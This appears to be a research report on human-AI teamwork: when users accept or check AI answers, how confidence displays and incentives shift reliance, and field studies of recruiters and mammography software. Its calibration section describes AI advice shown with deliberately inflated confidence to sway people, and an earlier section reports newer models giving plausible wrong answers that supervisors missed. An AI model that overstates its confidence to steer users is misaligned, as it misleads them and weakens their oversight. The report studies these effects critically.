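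Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, measured how well this holds as models grow. They compared 32 models from three families, OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM project. Some were "raw" models trained only to predict text, and others were also trained to follow instructions, often through human feedback. The tasks were addition, anagrams, locating cities, science questions and text transformations such as reordering a schedule. The researchers used a human study to score each question's difficulty as the percentage of people expected to fail it, and they gave each model every question in 15 phrasings.

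The larger, instruction-trained models were right more often, and all models did worse on questions that people find harder. But the models remained unreliable even on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest difficulty level. The main exception was easy science questions, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly.

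Such progress can leave team utility unchanged. Suppose half of the questions look easy and half look hard, and the user accepts the model's answers to the easy ones and solves the hard ones, with λ = 0.5, β = 1 and a = 1. An old model is right on 90% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones. A new model is right on 70% of the hard ones and does no better on the easy ones. Standalone accuracy rises from 65% to 80%, but team utility stays at 0.65 because the user was already solving the hard questions. If the improvement leads the user to accept the model's answers to those too, team utility falls to 0.60.

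The newer models also tended to give a plausible wrong answer where earlier models frequently avoided the question, which at least alerted the user. In a second study with people, supervisors frequently overlooked these errors on difficult questions. So the models became more accurate but, in one respect, harder to supervise. Zhou and colleagues call the newer models less reliable, meaning less predictable for a person, and their title is easy to misread as a claim about accuracy.

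The newest model in that study was a 2023 version of GPT-4, which current systems have long surpassed. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures in models from 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these anecdotes don't show how often the models fail. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, tested this more systematically by changing well-known puzzles so that the answers became trivial. Models that reason at length before answering tended to solve the originals and fail the easy versions, apparently because they had memorised the originals. A user who had seen a model solve the famous puzzle would have no reason to check its answer to the easy one.

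Stronger models' performance may track human difficulty more closely. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on finding words that fit spelling rules. It reports that the proprietary models found more of the words and that their performance matched human difficulty more closely. But the models still missed a few words that people find easy, such as "data" and "papa", more than 92% of the time.

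By 2026, strong models could also succeed on items that people found hard. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found that models generally did better on the items that more people got right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong, and the researchers found no single feature that explained this. Users who solved these items themselves would do far worse than users who accepted the model's answers. When a model is strong, advising users to check the hard items can therefore direct their effort to the cases where it helps least.

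Other possible guides to when a model will fail have also done poorly in recent tests. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models sat a graduate economics exam and separately rated the difficulty of each task. They could pick out the very hardest tasks, but on the rest their ratings barely matched their success, and red herrings hurt their performance most on tasks they had rated easy. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on everyday questions with a hidden trap and found almost no relation between how natural a question sounded and how often models fell for the trap.

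Experience with one model may not carry over to a better one either. In the same study, the pairs with the most similar failures consisted entirely of weaker open-weight models, such as versions of DeepSeek-V4, while all five of the least similar pairs included Claude Opus 4.7. Someone who had learned where the weaker models fail could predict another weak model's errors fairly well, but not those of Opus 4.7.

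The errors of better models may look more human. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared the wrong answers of people and two open-weight models on 56 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Software trained to tell human errors from machine errors did better on the less accurate model settings. The study covered only two models, neither among the strongest, and didn't test whether people overlook human-like errors more often.

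Errors that resemble human ones affect the team differently from errors on questions people find easy. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in an everyday reasoning problem made people and language models fail in similar ways, and the errors were consistent across models. Even a user who learns that such problems are risky may gain little by solving them alone, because human accuracy on them is also low. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, a user who is right 70% of the time on these problems should accept any answer that is at least 45% likely to be right. By contrast, any user could correct a model's mistake on an easy addition problem, but few would think to check for one.

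## Laboratory experiments with human users

The simulated users in those computations follow rules that a researcher chose. They learn where an AI fails, treat its confidence as accurate, and skip work when the benefit doesn't justify the effort. Since 2019, several research groups have tested whether people follow these rules, mostly in short online studies with tasks that need no special knowledge.

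### Learning where an AI fails

Bansal and colleagues (2019) built their assembly-line game to find out whether people can learn an AI's error region. Players decided whether box-like objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object, and the player either accepted it or pressed a "compute" button that always gave the right answer. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and computing earned nothing. In the accept-or-solve model, these payoffs correspond to β = 4, λ = 1 and a = 1, so the acceptance threshold is 80%. The game assigned defects at random, so players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. They could only learn when Marvin was wrong, from the payoff after each object.

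Each version of the game had 25 players from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter as probable spam. The remaining players came closer to the best possible play as the game went on. One player, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to override it on small red circles and then lost money on small blue ones. They made most of their mistakes in the first 45 rounds, before working out that colour didn't matter. Players scored higher when one combination of two features described all of Marvin's errors than when it took two combinations, and lower when the objects had more visible features.

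Bansal and colleagues also made the errors less regular. In two versions, Marvin was wrong on 85% or 70% of the objects in its error region and always right on the rest. Players found these harder to learn than a region where Marvin was always wrong, but the share who chose the better action still rose towards 100%. In another version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects in the region and 15% of those outside it, and the share stayed close to 50%.

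The payoffs may explain part of this failure. When Marvin is right 85% of the time outside the region, accepting an answer there is worth only 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when it is always right, so players had less to gain from learning the pattern. But this version is the most realistic, because trained models usually make some errors outside any group of cases that a user could describe. In the earlier comparison of AIs with 90% and 95% accuracy, the less accurate AI was the better teammate only if the user spotted more than 56% of its errors. By the end of the game, players would probably have met that condition if the errors were regular, but probably not if they were scattered. Dropping the lowest scorers makes learning look easier than it was for the whole group.

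In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, the same researchers changed Marvin halfway through a game of 150 objects, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the new error region lay inside the old one, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For another, it included objects that Marvin used to get right. The first group did better than players whose AI never changed, while the second did worse, even though their AI had become more accurate, because they had to learn the new region.

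The payoffs make this costly. A player who knew the old region perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. If all the new errors fell outside that region, the player would earn 0.2 cents per object until they noticed the change, and only 3.4 cents after learning the new region.

Real updates can be more disruptive than this one. Even in that worst case, the new Marvin keeps 81% of the old one's correct answers. When the researchers retrained classifiers on 5,000 examples instead of 200, the new versions kept 40% to 76%, depending on the dataset and type of model. Most updates change the training data much less, so these figures probably overstate the usual disruption.

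Developers can also tell users where an AI fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested this in three experiments by giving people details of how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. The descriptions could improve the team's results, but the benefit depended on how obvious the AI's failures already were and on whether people could correct an answer once they knew it was wrong. Likewise, the clerk in the earlier example must be able to read the handwritten invoices that the AI gets wrong. The descriptions had no significant effect on people's ratings of the AI's helpfulness or their trust in it, so user ratings alone would not have shown the improvement.

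### Generalising from a few answers

Players saw dozens of examples of Marvin's one weakness, but someone who uses a language model for many different tasks has to guess from a few answers how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make this guess. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, covering subjects from law to mathematics. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, 15 from each participant, who was paid $2.50.

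For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes were predictable, and BERT, a small language model from 2018, predicted them better than larger and newer models did. Vafa and colleagues used the predictions to work out which questions people would give to each of several language models after a short interaction. When mistakes mattered little, larger models matched people's expectations better. When mistakes mattered a lot, the trend reversed, and more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose for them, because people became overconfident after seeing them succeed.

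An example adapted from the paper shows why the penalty for mistakes matters. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Suppose the three kinds of question are equally common, λ = 0.5 and the user solves every question correctly. The first model's user accepts its arithmetic and solves the rest, for a team utility of 0.67. The second model's user sees it handle advanced mathematics and accepts everything, for a team utility of (2 − β)/3. The two teams do equally well if mistakes carry no penalty (β = 0), but at β = 1 the second team gets only 0.33. If its user knew about the gap in single-variable calculus, the team would get 0.83. The second model can answer every question the first can, so it is the worse choice only because of what its user believes.

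The evidence for this reversal is indirect. Participants judged an unnamed model for a flat fee and did not delegate real work to it. The finding about large models depends on the software's predictions of what people would believe. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may fail on different tasks.

In a 2026 experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 577 Americans watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. The researchers randomly set the tool to fail on one, three or five of the ten, and the failures fell on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where they would write the instructions themselves and earn 50 cents for each success. A random price decided whether they got to use it, so the best strategy was to bid what the chance was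 worth to them.

A person who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid about 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on that rate. The actual average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. A fall of 20 cents in the tool's apparent value lowered bids by only 6 cents. The low bids after a good demonstration may be partly sensible, because participants could have doubted their own ability to write the instructions. Still, reliance responded weakly to accuracy, so an AI that improves from 50% to 90% may gain far fewer users than the improvement justifies.

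People also didn't clearly penalise surprising errors. Average bids were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a gap that chance could explain. The researchers planned the sample to detect differences of about 5 cents, so a smaller effect may exist. In a survey, participants who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams lowered their general expectations of AI significantly more, but they kept paying to use it.

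### Tuning errors and confidence

A developer who knows users' strengths can choose which kinds of mistake an AI makes to suit them. Inkpen and Michelucci (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, studied how trading true positives (problems the AI correctly flags) against true negatives (harmless cases it correctly clears) affected users of different skill. The team's performance depended significantly on the users' expertise and on how well the AI's errors matched their strengths. Novices improved with the AI's help but didn't reach its accuracy. Whether people improved also depended on how good they thought the AI was compared with themselves.

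Suppose two AIs each judge 200 cases, half of them real problems. The first finds 95 of the problems and raises 35 false alarms. The second finds 65 and raises five. Both are right 80% of the time. A user who corrects four out of five false alarms but never notices a miss reaches 94% accuracy with the first AI and 82% with the second. A user who corrects four out of five misses but never notices a false alarm reaches 82% with the first and 94% with the second. If the first AI raised 45 false alarms instead of 35, it would be right only 75% of the time, but the user who catches false alarms would still reach 93% with it.

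Changing how an AI reports its confidence is easier than changing its errors, and it can help even when the original confidence was accurate. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) gave participants 32 two-choice questions on each of four subjects. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their mark. Greater confidence raised the pay for a right answer and lowered it for a wrong one. Participants knew the advice was right about 80% of the time but never learned whether a particular answer was right.

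The table shows their accuracy when the advice came with roughly calibrated confidence.

| Task | Participants | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art period of a painting | 68 | 63.7% | 75.5% |
| City in a photograph | 79 | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| Sarcasm in online comments | 49 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Income from personal details | 50 | 70.1% | 73.6% |

The advice helped on every task, but on each one people would have done better by copying it. In about half of the cases they didn't move their mark. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model on these responses to predict when people would move and how far. They used it to find a way of displaying the AI's confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate. The new display never changed which answer the AI recommended. It stretched the confidence and could also raise its minimum. For example, adding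 1 to the log-odds would turn 50% into 73%, 60% into 80% and 90% into 96%. Tests with new participants on all four tasks showed that this more confident advice could improve people's final answers.

By Blackwell's theorem, a rational user who knew about the rescaling would gain nothing from it, because the rescaled scores keep the same order and so carry the same information. The gain comes from people who give advice too little weight. Kong and colleagues estimate that weight at 0.285 of the rational one, which suggests that an AI would have to display about 99% to move such a person as much as an 80% answer should. But a clerk who took the 99% at face value would never check the answer.

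The experiment also leaves out two things that matter at work. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, so its mistakes were ones that people tend to make. Participants also got no feedback, so they couldn't discover that the advice was overconfident. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use.

### Paying people to think for themselves

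People in that study always answered first, so the advice couldn't save them any effort. Holstein and colleagues tested the accept-or-solve choice directly. They gave 180 people five minutes to label up to 30 distorted photographs, each showing one of 16 kinds of object. Participants saw the AI's label and one of four confidence levels, from very low to very high. They could accept the label with one click or solve the image on a separate screen. Solving took time they could have spent on other images, which created a checking cost. Pay depended only on right answers, so the mistake penalty was effectively zero.

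The experiment compared three ways of paying participants, with 60 people in each group. The first group earned 6 pence for every right answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had solved the image themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had solved the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI is unsure |
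|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

The bonuses changed what people did, as the threshold formula predicts. But many participants chose to solve an image themselves and then entered the AI's label, and some said they did it for the money. A bonus for independent work is hard to limit to the people who do that work when they have already seen the AI's answer.

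The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Compared with the first group, accuracy was one point higher with the targeted bonus (paid only when the AI was unsure) and one point lower with the bonus on every image. The paper reports both differences as highly significant, but the standardised effect of the targeted bonus is only 0.09. With 60 people per group, an effect of that size would normally give a t value of about 0.5, which is far from significant, whereas the paper's weighted analysis gives 5.04. The same doubt applies to the gain from 49.9% to 57.3% on images where people outperform the AI. The fall in acceptance is large enough to be significant under any reasonable analysis.

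The targeted bonus also slowed people down, so accuracy alone doesn't measure the payoff. Multiplying the average number of images by the accuracy gives about 16.3 right answers per person without a bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. Wrong answers fell from about 9.1 to 8.2. The team therefore gains from the targeted bonus only if a wrong answer costs slightly more than a right one is worth. For work like sorting photographs, the bonus could easily lose money.

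The first group's choices also show that people use confidence when it is easy to read. They accepted 73% of the AI's answers on images where the AI does better than people and 22% where people do better.

### Comparing better and worse models

In the studies above, the AI's answers were mostly simulated or came from a single model. ChatBench (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers one of two language models, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, to help with questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the part that Kong and colleagues reanalysed, workers first gave their own answer and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's response and gave a final answer.

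| | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7% | 79.5% |

Across both groups, people working alone were right 61.2% of the time. The better model was clearly the better assistant. Workers who used it started slightly behind the others and gained 8.1 points more. The reanalysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. It leaves out questions on which the AI didn't commit to an answer, which may make both models look better than they are.

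Workers underweighted both AIs to nearly the same degree. When GPT-4o contradicted them, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that weighed the worker's confidence against the AI's accuracy on each question would have followed it 92% of the time and reached 87.7% accuracy. With Llama, the same rule would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues attribute this drop to the workers' ability to read the model's reasoning and judge whether it made sense, which the rule could not do. More trust would therefore have helped only the users of the stronger model, GPT-4o.

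Because people underused both models, the 9.7-point gap between the models became a 5.6-point gap between the teams. If about the same share of the gap carried over in other settings, a model that was two points better alone would improve the team by little more than one point. Other differences between models, such as the sharper confidence in Li and Steyvers's dots experiment, could easily outweigh that.

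ChatBench fairly tests whether a better AI gives better advice, but it only partly tests whether a less accurate AI can be the better teammate. GPT-4o was more accurate than Llama, and Kong and colleagues estimate that its evidence also overlapped less with the workers' own, so even a rational user would have preferred it. In the models of Athey and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues, a better AI can do worse because it makes people lazier. That could not happen in ChatBench, because the workers finished their own thinking before they saw any advice.

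*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) offered a wider range of models to more skilled users. In two trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players in nine teams worked with 16 AI agents with accuracies between 30% and 80%. The teams picked their agents before each round, knowing them only by nicknames, so the researchers didn't assign model quality at random but could observe how players judged it.

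In one part of the game, an AI could answer on the team's behalf unless the team had muted it. A right answer earned 10 points, and a wrong one could lose the team 5 points and its chance at the question. One agent, with 90% confidence, interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured hat to answer "Willy Wonka". The answer was Christ, and the team muted the agent at once. Muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, and the teams got 79% of the points they would have gained with perfect foresight. However, Gor and colleagues found that 73% of muting decisions came later than the ideal moment and only 9% came exactly on time. Some delay is unavoidable, because a team has only twenty questions per game in which to learn how reliable an agent is.

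In the other part, the players agreed on an answer and then saw the answers of two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation. They could keep their answer or change it. Teams stuck with a wrong answer despite a correct AI suggestion (3.9%) more often than they switched from a right answer to a wrong suggestion (1.7%). When the players and an AI disagreed, the AI's confidence score was almost no help in telling who was right.

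Gor and colleagues blame poor calibration, but even perfect calibration would leave part of this problem unsolved. Suppose a person gets a yes-or-no question right 90% of the time, and an AI gives an answer with an accurate 90% confidence. If their errors are unrelated, each is equally likely to be wrong when they disagree, so the person should treat the AI's 90% as 50%. A person who is right 80% of the time should treat it as 69%. Taking a confidence score at face value is therefore wrong for someone who has already reached a different answer, though it is right for someone who hasn't yet formed a view, as in the accept-or-solve model.

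An AI's agreement also misled the players. When one of the two AIs repeated the team's wrong answer, teams failed to adopt the other's correct suggestion more often, in 64.5% of cases. Stronger teams were especially prone to this error. It resembles the correlation neglect in Kong and colleagues' model, with a second AI in place of shared evidence. With practice, the teams' error rate on these questions fell from 28% to 18% over the tournament rounds.

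### Which assumptions survive

The table compares the assumptions of the earlier models with what people did.

| Assumption | Result with people |
|---|---|
| Users learn simple, regular errors | Supported in Bansal and colleagues' game, where players saw the payoff after every decision |
| Users learn where a model fails when its errors are scattered | Contradicted in the same game |
| Users can tell from a few answers where else a model will succeed | Contradicted by Vafa and colleagues when mistakes are expensive |
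| Users know how reliable the AI is | Contradicted by the weak response of bids in Anthis and colleagues' study and by late muting in Gor and colleagues' |
| Users take stated confidence at face value | Contradicted by Vodrahalli and colleagues and by Kong and colleagues' reanalysis |
| Users accept every answer above a fixed threshold | Contradicted by Gor and colleagues, whose players also reacted to whether a second AI agreed |
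| Users weigh effort against reward | Supported by Holstein and colleagues, although many participants found a way to collect the bonus without the effort |

The ways people depart from the theory's assumptions don't all favour the same kind of AI. If people give advice too little weight, the team loses part of the benefit of a more accurate model, so a slightly less accurate model whose errors are easier to learn has a smaller gap to close. If people become overconfident in a model after a few good answers, the more capable model can do more damage. But scattered errors are hard to learn at any level of accuracy, so a developer gains nothing by giving up accuracy unless the errors also become more regular.

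A direct test of the central claim would randomly assign people to real AIs of different accuracy and let them choose to skip the work. Three existing studies each lack part of this design. Bansal and colleagues let players skip the work but simulated the AI. Holstein and colleagues used one AI for everyone. The ChatBench workers in the reanalysis had to answer before they saw any advice, so they could not skip the work.

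## Studies of professionals and deployed systems

One experiment with professionals, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, comes close to a direct test. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to AIs of different accuracy and let them decide how much effort to put in. The experiment shows a clear effect on effort but only a doubtful one on results, though it is often cited as evidence that a weaker AI can make a better teammate.

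### Recruiters with stronger and weaker AIs

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard, hired 181 recruiters with at least a year of experience through an online freelancing platform. He paid them their usual hourly rate, $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested adults' mathematics, so he knew the right answer for every applicant.

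A quarter of the recruiters had no AI. The others saw recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and their instructions included this figure. The 85% AI was the best of the algorithms that about 400 software engineers had written for an earlier study, and the 75% AI combined two average ones. The recruiters first judged 12 practice applications with feedback, eight of them with the AI, and then 32 without feedback. The table covers those 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figure for each group with AI is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated difference between the two groups.

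| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score from 1 to 10, counting confidence | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference far too large to be chance. They made the right decision only one percentage point more often, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p = 0.52). The gap was clearer on the ten-point scale, which gives more credit for confident right answers, but still borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06), so the evidence that recruiters decided better with the weaker AI is only suggestive.

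Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, while those with the weaker AI took ten seconds longer. The weaker AI therefore changed behaviour, although the title suggests that the better one made recruiters careless. These results only partly fit Athey and colleagues' model, in which any useful AI reduces effort. Recruiters with the weaker AI opened few additional sections of the applications, and may have spent the extra time weighing the AI's assessment against their own.

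If the one-point gain were real, each additional right decision would cost only about $13, because the extra time costs about 13 cents per application at $40 an hour. But the 85% AI working alone would have been more accurate than both groups and taken no recruiter time. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that recruiters added nothing to the accuracy of the 75% AI and lowered that of the 85% AI by more than ten points. He would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

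Collins also doubts that the accuracy figures caused the difference in behaviour, because the instructions differed in other ways. They described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Participants could hardly have told the two apart from eight practice cases, since the 85% AI would be right on about seven and the 75% AI on about six.

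The 75% AI helped more than the 85% AI only among experienced recruiters. For the 113 who reported considerable recruitment experience, the 75% AI raised accuracy by 3.1 points and the 85% AI by 1.0. For the other 49, the gains were 0.4 and 2.5 points. Experienced recruiters also gained less from the near-perfect AI (10.9 points against 16.8) because they overrode it more. These subgroup estimates have standard errors of roughly two to four points, so the pattern is tentative.

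The experiment doesn't give a reliable accepted share either. Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters followed the 75%-accurate AI 53% of the time. If following means making the decision the AI recommended, they must have overruled about 95% of its mistakes to reach 75.4% accuracy, even though they were right only 72% of the time without help. The paper may define following more narrowly.

Some summaries have made the results sound stronger than they are. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with no AI, but the table shows that they did slightly better. Dell'Acqua's abstract says that recruiters with the weaker AI improved as they learned to work with it, but their advantage over the group without AI was 3.3 points in the first half of the main task and 3.1 in the second.

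In December 2024 the paper was still unpublished, its preregistration was under embargo, and Collins was calling for a replication. A later article, HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, calls the results "clear and striking" but still cites a 2022 working paper.

### Professionals with different language models

Experiments with language models can compare many models of different strengths at once. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or to no AI. Their tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier's contract, took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the $15 fee.

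Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%, or roughly two minutes. Merali measured quality on the tasks that needed no outside tools. People working alone averaged 3.5, and people using a model averaged about 4.3 whichever one they had. The weakest models' unedited answers scored about 3.3 to 3.7 and the strongest models' about 5 to 6, so people improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse.

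Merali suggests that people settle for a fixed standard of quality. There is reason to doubt this, because 4.3 is below the grade that earned the bonus. Many people with the strongest models could have doubled their fee by submitting the model's answer unchanged, so they may have failed to recognise how good it was. The stronger model was still the better teammate, since people using it reached the same quality in less time. Participants had only a text chat without tools, so the results may not carry over to AI agents that do more of the work themselves.

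An earlier paper, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), found that translators did produce better work with models trained using more computation. In its experiment, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or none. For each tenfold increase in training computation, they worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators.

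Neither experiment supports using a weaker model, but a stronger one doesn't always help. According to Dell'Acqua, Glaeser and colleagues found in 2021 that algorithms improved restaurant inspections, but that more sophisticated ones brought no further benefit. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and collaborators of hundreds of radiologists. The AI outperformed about three quarters of the radiologists, yet those who had it did no better on average than those who didn't. They gave its predictions too little weight and double-counted evidence they shared with it. Moehring argues, in line with Kong and colleagues' model, that a slightly weaker AI trained on information the radiologist doesn't have can sometimes help more.

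### Computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection is software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to examine. US regulators approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for its use in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

Developers set this software to mark many areas. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, a British study, 64% of cases had at least one mark. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a test with 120 cases, the software marked something on 82% of the mammograms without cancer, but marked the cancer in only 16 of the 31 cancer cases.

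The largest studies compared mammograms read with and without computer-aided detection software. *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) used data from 43 facilities, seven of which had the software. A later analysis, summarised by NEJM Clinician, covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. In the table, a recall means calling a woman back for more tests, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist correctly clears.

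| Study | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues, 1998–2002 | No change in the detection rate | Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by 19.7% |
| Analysis in NEJM Clinician, 1998–2006 | No change in the share of cancers found | Recalls rose from 8.4% to 8.9% |
| Lehman and colleagues, 2003–2009 | 4.1 per 1,000 women with and without | Specificity was 91.6% with and 91.4% without |

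Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* gives the false-alarm and biopsy figures for the 2007 study. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a review, cites a study in which marked images took 19% longer to interpret and recalls rose by 11%.

In the screening example, the AI that raised more false alarms was better whenever a miss was worse than about six checks. A missed cancer is much worse than that, so mammography seems like an ideal case for over-flagging. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, on the most optimistic view, the software helps find one more cancer per 1,000 women while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. If dismissing a mark takes two seconds, each extra cancer takes one to two hours of a radiologist's time, which is well worth it. The results were disappointing because radiologists using the software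 didn't find the extra cancers in practice, not because the checks took too long.

Radiologists may overlook some cancers that the software marks, and the lack of a mark elsewhere can mislead them. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software hadn't marked it. In their own data, the 107 radiologists who read both ways found 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result.

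Some of the evidence is positive. In the 120-case test, 19 radiologists found cancer in 42.1% of their readings of cancer cases with the software, up from 32.2% without it, while recalls of women without cancer rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. That is about two extra recalls for each extra cancer found, in a test where a quarter of the cases had cancer. At five cancers per 1,000 women, the same rates would mean about 140. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that another researcher, Gromet, found more cancers detected with only a small rise in recalls when one radiologist used the software.

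All of these studies compare an aid with no aid, so they test whether over-flagging helps, not whether a weaker model is a better aid than a stronger one. The three large ones are also observational and use software from before 2010. Their results did little to change practice. According to the review, 92.3% of US digital mammography practices were using the software in 2016, so wide adoption is poor evidence that an aid improves decisions.

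### Why field data rarely settle the question

Firms seldom keep an old model running alongside its replacement, so researchers rarely see what the same people would have done with the weaker one. Dell'Acqua adds that firms don't choose at random whether to introduce AI or how good it is. A hospital that buys better software may also have better staff. A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed.

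Most organisations record decisions but not the time people spend checking, and users' own estimates are unreliable. Qi and Wang cite an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced software developers believed AI tools had saved them time but took 19% longer with the tools. Measuring only speed is also misleading. Qi and Wang cite a 2026 study in which AI made customer-service chats more efficient but substantially lowered customers' ratings.

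The decision often determines which outcomes can be observed. An employer learns how well the people it hired perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants are suitable. One model recommends 50 people, 45 of them suitable, and another recommends 20, 19 of them suitable. An employer that followed each model and looked only at its hires would see success rates of 90% and 95% and prefer the second model, although the first is right about 90 of the 100 applicants and the second about only 68. Mammography is unusual because cancer registries also record which women developed cancer after a clear result.

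### A field trial of two models

A firm could avoid these problems by running two models side by side. It should randomly assign people, not cases, to a model. If the model changed from case to case, people could not learn its errors or adjust their effort, so the trial would remove the effects it was meant to measure. The firm should describe both models in the same words and run the trial until people's habits settle.

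For each model, the trial would measure:

- **Accepted share (κ):** the software logs every case and whether the person used the AI's answer as it stood.
- **Accepted accuracy (r):** experts judge a random sample of the accepted answers without knowing which model produced them.
- **Human accuracy (a) and checking cost (λ):** colleagues work out another random sample of the accepted cases without AI, and the firm records their results and times. The difference between their time and the time people took to accept the AI's answer gives λ. Using accepted cases matters, because people may be more accurate on these than on the cases they choose to solve.

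Handling the same cases in two ways has been done before. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* reports an English trial of 31,057 women, in which about 28 of every 30 had their mammograms read both by two radiologists and by one radiologist using computer-aided detection software.

Suppose the clerk's firm finds that clerks accept 80% of the stronger model's suggestions and 60% of the weaker model's, and that 96% and 99% of the accepted suggestions, respectively, are right. With a = 0.95, λ = 0.25 and β = 1, the gain over working alone is 0.216 per invoice with the stronger model and 0.198 with the weaker one. With β = 10, the gains are 0.288 and 0.414, so the weaker model is the better choice. The firm therefore has to decide how serious a mistake is before it can choose a model.

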